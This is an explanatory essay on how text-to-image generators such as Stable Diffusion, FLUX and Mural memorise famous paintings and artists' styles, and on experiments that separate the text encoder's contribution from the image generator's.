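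They had ChatGPT write five prompts for each painting and generated 500 images per prompt. The table shows how many images passed a threshold for similarity to the original.

| Prompt | *Almond Blossom* | *The Starry Night* |
|---|---|---|
| Only the keywords, including "Van Gogh" | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Short caption on the subject | 93.0% | 56.8% |
| Long caption on the subject | 90.4% | 41.4% |
| Unrelated scene that contains the keywords | 37.0% | 18.6% |
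| Caption without "Van Gogh" | 5.4% | 35.6% |

The generator produced *Almond Blossom* about as often from reworded captions as from the bare keywords. Even a prompt about a library with a book open at the painting produced a similar image in 37% of cases. The generator seems to respond to the combination of words, however the caption is phrased.

Naseh and colleagues set the threshold by hand for each picture, at 0.70 for *Almond Blossom* and 0.83 for *The Starry Night*, so the two columns aren't comparable. The lower threshold may also count other paintings of flowering branches as matches. These percentages measure resemblance and would probably be lower if only exact copies counted.

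*The Starry Night* often appeared in generated images even when the prompt didn't name Van Gogh, as with "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination." The encoder may link "starry night" to Van Gogh, but the generator could also have learned the link itself, since those words occur with the picture in thousands of captions. Similarly, pictures of his painting of almond blossom made up about 52% of the entries whose captions contain both "almond" and "blossoming". His works made up only about 2% of the entries for "sunflowers", which Naseh and colleagues give as the reason that word may not produce his style without his name.

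Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (*Finding NeMo*, 2024) searched for the part of the generator that triggers such copying. They used 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images, either exactly or with the same composition and small variations. Their method, NeMo, compares each neuron's activity on a memorised prompt with its usual activity on ordinary prompts. It switches off the neurons whose activity stands out until different seeds no longer produce the same picture, then switches back on any that make no difference.

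For exact copies, a median of four neurons remained, and 28 prompts depended on a single neuron. Switching these neurons off lowered the similarity to the original image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The images still matched their prompts about as well as before. For looser copies, the median was 21 neurons.

A few neurons can't contain a whole picture, however. They belong to the value matrices $W_V$ in the U-Net's cross-attention, so each one turns a text vector into a single number, which can trigger a picture but can't describe it. Hintersdorf and colleagues also say that these neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out. The neurons take the text vectors as input, including the padding that Kim and No found necessary for exact copies, so the encoder and the generator both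 take part in the trigger.

Some neurons also help reproduce more than one picture. Two in the first cross-attention layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, were involved in 17% of the exact copies. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that the neurons for different sets of memorised images overlap heavily. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that optimised text vectors can still reproduce memorised images after the neurons NeMo identified are removed. The rest of the generator must therefore still hold the images' details, unless the vectors themselves supply them.

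### Copying a work and painting in a style

Copying *The Starry Night* and painting a bicycle in Van Gogh's manner are different abilities, and evidence of one doesn't establish the other. The generator can learn to make the copy from a single picture that occurs thousands of times in the training data. To paint the bicycle, it must have learned something that Van Gogh's pictures share and be able to apply it to a subject he never painted.

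A learned embedding can capture an artist's usual subject instead of the style. If the example pictures are all sunflowers and every output contains sunflowers, the vector has captured a subject. To test for style, one should fit the vector to several of the artist's works with different subjects, ask for a subject the artist never painted, and compare the result with works left out of the fitting. As before, the control is to repeat the test with an artist whose work is newer than the training data.

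In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) measured separately whether a generated image evokes an individual work and how much of that work the generator reuses. They generated ten images from each of the titles of 374 artworks, album covers and photographs, and of 393 films and series. They counted an image as recognised if its CLIP similarity to the original was above 0.7, a criterion that agreed with the majority of three human raters in 91% of cases. They then divided each recognised image into 16 patches and counted the patches that closely matched some part of the original.

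| Model | Images recognised as the work | Patches reused in recognised images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 62.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 57.2% | 25.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.5% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 48.9% | 26.3% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 40.1% | 10.8% |

These figures are for the artworks, covers and photographs. Even in recognised images, most patches didn't match the original, so a generator can evoke a work without copying much of it. The models differ in their encoders, generators and training images, so the ranking doesn't show which of these differences produced it.

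De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also replaced the titles with literal descriptions of the pictures. Recognition fell in every model, but generally by less than when they swapped one word of the title for a synonym, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream". A model can therefore produce a famous picture from a description without its name. But a generator that never learned the work can also produce something similar from the description, so this test needs descriptions of newer pictures as a control.

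A title can fail to produce a work even when the work is common in the training data. *The Kiss* appears often in LAION, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 almost never produced the painting from its title, which is also an ordinary phrase. Across the still images, this model's recognition was higher for works with more distinctive titles (a rank correlation of 0.50) and lower for more recent works (−0.63). *The Kiss* is a good candidate for a learned embedding, because the generator may have learned the painting without learning to produce it from those two words.

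By both trends, the Mona Lisa should be easy for a generator to reproduce, since it is old and its title is distinctive. But De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic excluded titles that contain a person's name, and give the Mona Lisa as their example. The studies of erasure, artist styles and memorisation described here don't report how often a generator produces it either. A direct test would prompt the generator with the title, a description without the title, and a learned embedding, using the same seeds for each, and would measure both how closely the images resemble the painting and how much of it they copy.

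## Exchanging the encoder and seeing which names survive

A fitted vector bypasses the encoder, but one can also keep the name in the prompt and exchange the encoder that processes it. If an artist's name no longer produces the artist's style and nothing else has changed, the old encoder must have contributed something that the new one doesn't. Developers have exchanged encoders in well-known models, but they usually changed other things at the same time.

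### Stable Diffusion 2 and Greg Rutkowski

Stability AI, the company that funds Stable Diffusion, released version 2 on 24 November 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, credits a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, with much better images. Users of the earlier version had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist known for fantasy scenes, to all kinds of prompts to get more impressive pictures. They soon found that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer produced images that closely resembled his work, according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). Photorealistic pictures of celebrities had also become harder to produce.

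Many users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the training data, but the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge, "There has been no specific filtering of artists here." The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports his explanation, the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, which was trained on pairs collected by the organisation LAION. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote.

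Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, calls it reasonable to assume that Stability AI wanted to avoid lawsuits, but Mostaque didn't answer when The Verge asked him about this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* claims that the company deleted famous modern artists' names from the captions but kept their pictures. If so, neither OpenCLIP nor the new U-Net could have learned the names, and the episode would not be evidence about where a model holds them. But the article offers no evidence for this, and Mostaque's account contradicts it.

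Mostaque's explanation is incomplete, because Stable Diffusion 1 also trained its U-Net on LAION's pictures, not OpenAI's. If version 1 could paint like Rutkowski, it must have learned how from LAION, whatever its encoder knew. LAION may have contained enough of his pictures for the U-Net to learn his style directly. Or OpenAI's CLIP may have given his name a vector close to those of other fantasy painters, so that the U-Net could use what it had learned from their pictures. The encoder contributed more than a label only in the second case.

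### What else changed in version 2

| Part | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | How the change could weaken a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-H | The name's vector may no longer be close to those of similar artists |
| Image generator | The original U-Net | A newly trained U-Net | It may have learned the link between name and style less well |
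| Training images | LAION-2B and subsets of it | Subsets of LAION-5B with a strict filter for adult content | The filter may have removed some of the artist's pictures |
| Padding | Repeats the end-of-text token | Exclamation marks | The generator receives fewer copies of CLIP's summary of the prompt |

The filter estimates the probability that each picture is unsafe and removes those above 0.1, a threshold that Stability AI describes as conservative in its model card. Fantasy paintings of bare-armed warriors could plausibly score above that.

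Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks later. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledges that the first filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the training images. The developers relaxed the filter and fine-tuned version 2.0 on the larger set. The notes *Stable Diffusion v1 vs v2* list 55,000 further training steps at the old filter threshold and 155,000 at 0.98. The company says version 2.1 "brings back many of the old prompts" and is much better at various art styles.

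If the encoder stayed frozen during this fine-tuning, as is usual, all of these gains came from the U-Net, and at least part of version 2.0's problem with styles was there too. This is the best evidence against blaming OpenCLIP alone, but it is thin, because Stability AI published no measurements with the announcement and didn't mention Rutkowski.

Rutkowski's case gives only weak support to the claim that the encoder held his name. The support would be much stronger if OpenAI's complete CLIP model could match his name to his paintings and OpenCLIP could not. If both could, Mostaque's explanation would be doubtful. One could also fit a vector to Rutkowski's paintings in Stable Diffusion 2.0, with a newer painter as a control, to test whether the U-Net could still produce his style.

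### How many pictures a generator needs

Counting Rutkowski's pictures in LAION should help to choose between these explanations. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (Willison, 2022) describes a project to examine about 12 million of Stable Diffusion 1's training images, all with high predicted aesthetic scores. Only 15 of their captions mention Greg Rutkowski, compared with 9,268 for Thomas Kinkade.

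LAION-2B is about 190 times larger than this subset. If Rutkowski's name were equally common throughout, about 2,900 captions would include it. But polished fantasy paintings probably have higher aesthetic scores than the average web picture, so the true number is probably lower, perhaps much lower.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh*, estimated how many pictures a model needs before it can imitate an artist or a face. They define the *imitation threshold* of a concept $j$ as

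$$\min\big\{k:\ \mathbb I^{\,j}\big(\mathcal M^{\,j}_k(p^{\,j})\big)=1\big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal M^{\,j}_k$ is a model whose training data contain exactly $k$ pictures of the concept, $p^{\,j}$ is a prompt that names it, and $\mathbb I^{\,j}$ is 1 if the concept is recognisable in the result. Measuring this directly means training a new model for each value of $k$. The paper estimates that this would cost about $10 million for a concept with 100,000 pictures, even with an efficient search over $k$.

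Instead, they compared artists and celebrities within existing models: Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. They collected 400 classical art styles, 400 modern art styles, 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and generated 1,000 images of each. To count training pictures, they searched the captions for the name and used an image-comparison network to check whether each picture showed the person or style. On average, only 60% of the pictures with the name in the caption did. They then sorted the names by count and looked for the count at which the generated images became clearly more similar to the real ones.

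That point was between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model and on whether the names belonged to people or art styles. This range helps in choosing test names. The name of an artist with 20 pictures in the training data will probably fail whichever encoder the model has, while Van Gogh's name, with about 213,000 pictures, will probably work.

It doesn't settle much for Rutkowski. Applying the 60% figure to 2,900 captions gives about 1,700 usable pictures, well above the threshold, but this is an optimistic estimate. We only know for certain that there were at least 15 captions, so he could have been on either side of the threshold.

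The threshold also can't separate the encoder's contribution from the generator's. Verma and colleagues must assume that nothing else associated with an artist's count affects how well the model imitates them. In Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder could well break that assumption, because an artist who appears often in LAION presumably also appeared often in OpenAI's collection, which the researchers couldn't count. The threshold might therefore partly reflect how many pictures CLIP needed to learn a name. It is also an estimate for a whole group of names, and a painter with a very distinctive style may need fewer pictures than most.

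Mostaque's account has another difficulty. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that CLIP can link a name to a face from a few dozen captioned pictures or fewer. If LAION had even a few hundred pictures by Rutkowski, OpenCLIP may have learned his name too.

### The same generator with different encoders

A clean way to compare encoders is to train the same generator on the same data and change only the encoder. Wang and colleagues did this with 12 encoders, training 27 models in total. They used the U-Net design of Stable Diffusion 2, with about 870 million parameters, and trained each model for 800,000 steps on the same 46 million pictures from LAION. A small linear layer converted each encoder's vectors to the width the U-Net requires for text input. Training each model took about seven days on 32 GPUs.

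They generated images for 1,600 prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each image matched its prompt. Repeating a run with another seed changed the scores by only about 0.004. The table gives the average scores for some of the encoders, using vectors either from the last layer or from a normalised average over all layers.

| Encoder | Parameters | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
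| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 354 million | 0.622 | not reported |
| T5-XXL | 4.7 billion | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.710 | 0.753 |
| bge-Gemma2 (Gemma 2 tuned to produce embeddings) | 9 billion | 0.737 | 0.789 |

Since the pictures and the generator design were the same, the encoder must account for the differences. Even after 800,000 training steps, the U-Net with CLIP hadn't learned to make up for what its encoder lacked. The most extreme result came from Mistral-7B, where the score fell from 0.675 to 0.375 when the U-Net received vectors from the first layer instead of the last. First-layer vectors identify the tokens but contain little information about the surrounding sentence. This U-Net fell far short of learning the rest from captions and pictures, although in principle a generator could.

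The prompts didn't test names, and two details of the set-up would have interfered with such a test. A language model had expanded the training captions, so it is unclear how often artists' names remained in them. A second language model, Gemma 2, expanded every test prompt into a detailed description of up to 80 words. Given "the Mona Lisa", Gemma 2 might well add folded hands and a hazy landscape, so the encoder would receive a description of the painting even if it held no information about the work itself.

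The design would work well for testing names if the expanded prompts were dropped. One would count how often each artist appears in the 46 million captions and give every model the same short prompts. If an artist's name works with every encoder, the generator probably needs only a distinguishable label from the encoder, since it can learn the rest from the shared pictures. Artists who appear in no captions would be the most informative. If a generator trained with T5 puts such a painter in the right century and one trained with CLIP doesn't, the T5 vectors must have supplied the period. An encoder with random weights would again serve as a baseline.

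### A small encoder in place of a large one

Training a generator from scratch takes much more compute than keeping a finished one and training a small encoder to imitate the original encoder's vectors. Ganz and Müller (2026) took the second approach in *The Weight Is Over* to make FLUX.2 Klein run on ordinary graphics cards. They also cite concurrent work, *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

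FLUX.2 Klein normally uses the 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 as its text encoder. Ganz and Müller replaced it with the 0.6-billion-parameter version and added a *translator* $g$, a small network that converts the small encoder's vector $s_i$ at each token $i$ into an approximation of the large encoder's vector $b_i$. They left the image generator unchanged.

| Encoder | Translator parameters | Difference from the original image (LPIPS) | CLIPScore |
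|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, different seed | none | 0.553 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 187 million | 0.514 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29 million | 0.661 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.5 million | 0.717 | 0.166 |

LPIPS measures how different two images look. With the largest translator, exchanging the encoder altered the images less by this measure than changing the seed did, though the images matched their prompts slightly less well. With the 29-million translator, the generator drew plausible but wrong content, and with the smallest, it drifted towards one style whatever the prompt.

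The vectors' similarity to the originals stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 for every translator, including those that produced useless images. Anyone who compares encoders only by vector similarity could therefore completely miss the loss of a name.

Ganz and Müller used only 24 prompts for the image comparison. The examples they show include an owl, a volcano and a bowl of ramen, and they report nothing about artists or famous works. They conclude that text conditioning doesn't need a large encoder, though elsewhere they limit the argument to simple prompts. A small encoder may well fail on names first, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters has less room for rare facts. "Plausible but wrong" could easily mean another painter of the same period.

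The best translators also handle each token separately, so they can't combine "mona" and "lisa". The small encoder has to do that before translation. Translators with attention could combine tokens, but Ganz and Müller found that these translators did worse than simpler ones of similar size.

A painter's style may survive the exchange only because the translator memorised the right vector for that name. Leaving some painters' names out of the translator's training text would prevent this. If FLUX.2 Klein still drew those painters' styles correctly, their vectors in Qwen3-4B would have to be more than arbitrary labels, by the same reasoning as in the DINO test.

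### Leaving out one of several encoders

Models with several encoders allow a simpler exchange. The experimenter gives one encoder the full prompt and the others the same prompt without the name. The exchange requires no new training, and the generator and its training data stay the same.

Stable Diffusion 3 suits this kind of test because Esser and colleagues switched its three text encoders off at random during training. The generator therefore learned to work with any subset of them. People often leave out T5 to save memory, which mainly makes writing inside images less accurate. This suggests that T5 matters more for spelling than for general content, but it doesn't show whether the model also stops recognizing some artists' names without T5.

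To find out, one would generate each artist's images once with the name only in the CLIP encoders and once with the name only in T5:

- If the style appears only with CLIP, its training on pictures may have made the difference.
- If the style appears only with T5, text alone was enough on the encoder's side, and the generator must have learned the look.
- If both work, either is sufficient. Removing just one encoder would have made it look unnecessary, even though the generator may normally use both.

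A generator can also come to rely on one encoder simply because that encoder's vectors are easier to use. If the generator fails to reproduce an artist's style with T5 alone, T5 may still hold facts about the artist. A probe on T5's vectors could check this.

Stable Diffusion XL can test Mostaque's explanation directly because it has both an OpenAI and an OpenCLIP encoder. If the name "Greg Rutkowski" affects its images at all, one can send the name through one encoder at a time. If his style appeared only through OpenAI's encoder, that would support Mostaque's explanation, this time with the same U-Net and training pictures. The test would still be imperfect, because this OpenCLIP encoder is larger than the one in Stable Diffusion 2 and the U-Net always received the name from both encoders in training.

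Lee and colleagues came close to such a test on FLUX.1 with HiRM's edited encoder, which changed only the CLIP side, but they measured the effect on nudity, not on artists.

### Mural: adding a frozen language model

In *Mural*, Jain, An and colleagues (2026) examine how much an image generator gains when it can use what a language model has learned. They connected a generator with 7 billion parameters to Qwen2.5, a language model of the same size that was trained only on text. The language model stays frozen, and only the generator's parameters are trained on the pictures.

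The two parts exchange information in every layer. At layer $l$, the image positions compute

$$Y^{l}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{l}_{\text{img}}\,\big[K^{l}_{\text{txt}};K^{l}_{\text{img}}\big]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\big[V^{l}_{\text{txt}};V^{l}_{\text{img}}\big].$$

This resembles the joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3, except that the text keys and values $K^{l}_{\text{txt}}$ and $V^{l}_{\text{txt}}$ come from frozen weights. Mural's generator can learn how to use the language model's keys and values but cannot change them. A one-way mask prevents the text positions from attending to the image.

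For comparison, Jain and colleagues trained a *dense* version from the same Qwen2.5 weights, with the same pictures and training procedure, but let all the weights change instead of freezing the language model. Within 2,000 steps, its score on a test of language and knowledge had dropped to chance.

They measured world knowledge with WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require facts they don't state. Their example prompt describes a large animal that is a symbol of national pride in Thailand, and the model has to work out that it should draw an elephant.

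| Version | GenEval (following simple instructions) | WISE (world knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, no frozen language model | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| With the frozen language model | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| The same model, writing out its reasoning first | not reported | 0.66 |

The frozen language model made almost no difference on simple instructions but raised the score for world knowledge by 0.07. Both versions trained on the same captions, so the improvement probably comes from facts in the language model. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the version with the language model uses twice as many parameters.

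Non-English prompts provide more convincing evidence. Mural could generate images from prompts in Hindi, Chinese and Italian, although all its training captions were in English. The dense version started from the same multilingual weights but produced nothing meaningful on this and similar tasks. The link between a Chinese word and its English equivalent must therefore have come from the frozen language model.

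One could easily extend this test to artworks by giving Mural the Chinese titles of the Mona Lisa and other paintings, choosing titles that share no letters with the English ones. If the paintings appeared, the language model would have connected the two names for each work in a form the generator could use. The knowledge of what the paintings look like could still come from the generator.

### Facts that don't reach the image

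The jump from 0.51 to 0.66 came without any change to the weights. Jain and colleagues had the language model use its knowledge of the world to write a more detailed prompt before the generator started. For the Thai animal, the language model could write "elephant", a word the generator had learned from captions.

So the language model already had many facts that didn't affect the image when it only processed the original prompt. The vectors for that prompt may not have contained the answer because the model hadn't yet computed it, or they may have contained it in a form that the generator couldn't use. Training a probe to read "elephant" from those vectors would help to distinguish these explanations.

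Written reasoning also makes the prompt longer and more visual, which could explain some of the improvement. An equally long description without the missing fact would be a good control. For an artwork, one could request "the painting stolen from the Louvre in 1911" with and without written reasoning. If the Mona Lisa appears only with the reasoning, the model can identify the painting, but the generator doesn't produce it from the riddle's vectors alone.

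Results for other models show that a bigger language model doesn't guarantee better knowledge in the images. Jain and colleagues list these WISE scores:

| Model | How it processes text | WISE | WISE with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP encoders | 0.43 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 encoders | 0.46 | not reported |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5, plus CLIP's pooled vector | 0.50 | not reported |
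| QwenImage | A 7-billion-parameter language model | 0.62 | not reported |
| MetaQuery-XL | A frozen language model | 0.55 | not reported |
| Janus-Pro | Trained jointly on text and images | 0.35 | not reported |
| Emu3 | Trained jointly on text and images | 0.39 | not reported |
| Bagel | Trained jointly on text and images | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Janus-Pro has 7 billion parameters and can answer questions in words, yet it scored below Stable Diffusion XL, whose CLIP encoders are much smaller. These models differ in their training pictures, size and design, so we can't use the table to isolate what any one encoder contributed. But the scores do show that a model can't always draw what its language component can describe.

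WISE scores are also poor evidence about individual artists. A generator can pass the elephant prompt only if it can already draw an elephant. With an obscure painter, the language model might supply the right name, but the generator might still be unable to reproduce the painter's style.

### One network for text and images

In Mural, one can still treat the language model as a text encoder. It outputs keys and values for each layer instead of a single table of vectors, and none of them depend on the image. An experimenter can store the keys and values for the prompt "Mona Lisa", change them and pass them to the generator.

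Other models have no separate text encoder. Transfusion processes text and images in a single transformer, and Chameleon produces both as one sequence of tokens. The same weights may help to answer a question about Leonardo and to draw the Mona Lisa's hands. Removing the weights that encode text would also remove the generator, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two holds knowledge of the painting.

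Experimenters can still test where in the sequence the information appears. If the text comes first and can't use information from the image, the activations at the text positions depend only on the prompt, and probes can test whether they contain the painter or the period. Experimenters can also replace these activations with those from another prompt while the image positions continue as before. If the Mona Lisa disappears, the text positions contained information needed to generate it. This doesn't show which weights store the painting, because text and image positions share the same weights.

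Another way to separate the abilities would be to teach a single network invented facts about a fictional painter, using only text, and then ask it for one of his pictures. If it draws the period and subjects correctly, what it learned from text has carried over to images. The mixed results on WISE suggest that this transfer can't be taken for granted.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't exchange a closed model's encoder or read its vectors. They can only compare prompts and images. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic could therefore measure how often Imagen 4 produced recognisable versions of famous pictures, but couldn't determine which part of the model was responsible.

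Some prompts are still more informative than others. A user could ask for a painting by its usual title, its title in another language, a plain description of its contents, or a historical fact such as the 1911 theft of the Mona Lisa. If a prompt about the theft produces the Mona Lisa without naming it, the system has connected the fact with the painting. That connection could be in a text encoder, in the generator, or in a language model that rewrites the prompt first. If the service displays the rewritten prompt and it contains the words "Mona Lisa", the user at least knows that the language model made the connection.

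A closed model's failures are even harder to interpret because the service may block living artists' names, replace them with general descriptions or refuse to copy a famous picture. If "Greg Rutkowski" produces a generic dragon, the model may never have learned his style, or the company may have blocked it. Trying small misspellings of the name, along with a description of his style, might reveal a filter, but it can't show whether the text encoder holds any knowledge of him.
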